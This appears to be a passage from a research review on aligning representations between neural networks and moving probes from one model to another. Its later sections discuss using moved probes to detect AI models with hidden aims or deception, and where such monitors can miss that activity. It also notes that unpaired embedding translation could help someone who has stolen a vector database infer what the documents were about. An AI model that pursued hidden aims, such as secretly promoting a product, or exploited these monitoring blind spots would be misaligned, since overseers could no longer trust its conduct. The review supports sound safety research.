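All of these maps assume that the two models represent the inputs in similar ways. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested this early on by applying the shared response model, a method from brain imaging, to four groups of ten image-recognition networks. The networks in each group had the same architecture and training data but different starting weights.

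They also proved that such an alignment can be perfect exactly when the similarities between images are the same in both networks. Let A and B hold the activation patterns of the two networks, with one column per image. The entries of AᵀA are the similarities between all pairs of images in the first network. If AᵀA = BᵀB, the singular value decompositions of A and B can be written with the same Σ and V, so A = U_AΣVᵀ and B = U_BΣVᵀ. Then B = (U_BU_Aᵀ)A, so the two sets of patterns differ only by a rotation. The converse also holds, because rotations preserve similarities.

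In the last layer before the output of simple convolutional networks, the shared responses explained 91% of the variance on one image set and 89% on another. They explained less in earlier layers and in a deeper architecture. Lu and colleagues suggest that rotations arise because the output layer can use any rotated version of the last layer equally well. Networks can therefore end up with different axes, but this explanation applies less directly to networks with different tasks or training data.

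The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as models grow more capable they converge on a single representation of the world, even if one learns from images and another from text. The main evidence was that measured similarity between models rises with the models' size.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size inflates these similarity measures even when two models have nothing in common. Wider models have more dimensions in which chance correlations can occur, and deeper models have more layers to compare, with researchers usually reporting the best match among all pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which input went with which and kept only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled scores. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared.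 The models still had similar close neighbours for each input, but not similar distances between inputs.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison mixes up two questions: whether agreement is local or global, and whether it concerns relations or distances. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the shortest network of links that joins all the inputs, then counted how many links two models shared. This overlap also grew with model size after the correction. When they required the distances to agree as well, the trend flattened both locally and globally.

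Both critiques limit what a rotation can do, because Lu and colleagues proved that a rotation can align two models perfectly only if all the similarities match. A general linear map can also correct unequal stretching, so it can work where distances disagree. A probe needs only one direction to carry over, and convergence averaged over all inputs neither guarantees that nor rules it out.

### Matching embeddings without pairs

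Stronger evidence for a common geometry comes from text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector for uses such as search. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between such models without any paired passages. Their method, vec2vec, trains on a million vectors from each model, computed from different passages. It passes both sets through a common network and penalises it in four ways:

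- if a second network can tell translated vectors from real ones;
- if a vector doesn't survive conversion into the common space and back;
- if it doesn't survive translation to the other model and back;
- if translation changes the similarities between passages.

Across 20 ordered pairs of text models, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one in 82% to 100% of cases on new passages from the same source. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training text, this accuracy was below 25% for half of the pairs and as low as 1% for two. The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair, accuracy was 1% with 10,000 vectors from the first model and 81% with 50,000. Training is unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best run.

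Moving a probe rarely requires a method that works without pairs, because a developer with access to both models can create as many pairs as needed. The method is more useful to someone who has stolen a database of vectors and wants to know what the documents were about. For probes, it matters because it shows that the geometry alone can determine the map, at least for text like that used in training. vec2vec's network is nonlinear, so the probe rule doesn't apply to it directly, but it would apply to a linear version, such as the one in *mini-vec2vec* (2025).

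### From concepts to hidden aims

A safety team would like to train a probe on a model whose hidden aim it knows, then move the probe to a model whose aims it doesn't know. Successful transfers of probes for truthfulness, sentiment or gardening support this plan only if aligning the two models on neutral text also aligns the activity that the hidden aim uses.

A ridge map can miss such activity without any visible sign. Like MindEye2's input layer for a new person, it ignores any part of an activation that isn't a linear combination of the activations used to fit it. If an aim shifted B's activations only at right angles to the fitting activations, the moved probe's score would not change. A Procrustes map would instead send the shift in an arbitrary direction. Thousands of texts will usually excite every direction a little, but ridge regression shrinks the map's weights most in the directions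 they excite least. If the fitting activations have a total squared size of s² along a direction, the map keeps s²/(s² + α) of the weight it would have without the penalty α. At s² = α/9, that is 10%.

This seems to matter in practice. Sadeghi and Becker's maps fitted the concept texts much worse than neutral text, and vec2vec did badly on medical records. When Chen and colleagues tried to make chat models follow formatting instructions, the moved vectors were weaker than the models' own. They suspect the cause is the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, which don't occur in the web text they used to fit the map. An assistant's hidden aim would presumably operate in conversations that contain these markers.

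The obvious remedy is to fit the map on conversations and agent transcripts too, which requires no labels. A developer can then check how well the map predicts B's activations on new text of that kind. This doesn't help if the aim becomes active only in a situation nobody thought to include.

Even with a perfect map, a moved probe can fail because the target model may not have the aim the probe was trained to detect. A map fitted on common text aligns what the two models represent about that text. Suppose model A secretly promotes a product and model B doesn't. B may still represent the idea of secret promotion, since it can understand a story about a dishonest salesman. The moved probe could then react to the story without detecting anything about B's own conduct.

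Truthfulness and sentiment can't test this, because they are properties of the text that both models receive. Sadeghi and Becker's third concept comes closer to a test. They asked each model the same 4,000 trivia questions and labelled a question "unknown" for that model if none of its six attempts was correct. Measured against the target model's labels, moved probes kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probe. Moved steering vectors were 30% to 79% as effective as the target's own at making it decline to answer questions it was unsure about. However, the models agreed fairly well on which questions they couldn't answer, so the moved probe may only recognise hard questions, like the probes that carried over between pretraining checkpoints.

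For deception, the evidence comes from prompted lies. Nyoma found that a probe trained on lies in one model family also worked in others. However, the prompts that asked for lies averaged 73 tokens, while the honest ones averaged 43. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to the same length, the probe still transferred between languages, but transfer between model families became more fragile. Puri and colleagues' atlas also has features related to secrets and deception, which they moved to two versions of Llama. They show examples of the resulting features and generated text, but do not report whether the directions detect a model that is deceiving someone.

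None of these studies moved a probe for a hidden aim from one model to another. A fair test would train the same hidden aim into models from two families, fit the map between them on text that doesn't reveal the aim, and compare the moved probe with one trained on the second model's own labels. It would also need a copy of the second model without the aim, because a probe that scored both copies alike would be detecting something in the text. The test should also fix the threshold in advance. Sadeghi and Becker measured only how well moved probes rank texts, and Tsatsos found that even within one model, a threshold chosen on one set of prompts didn't carry over to another.
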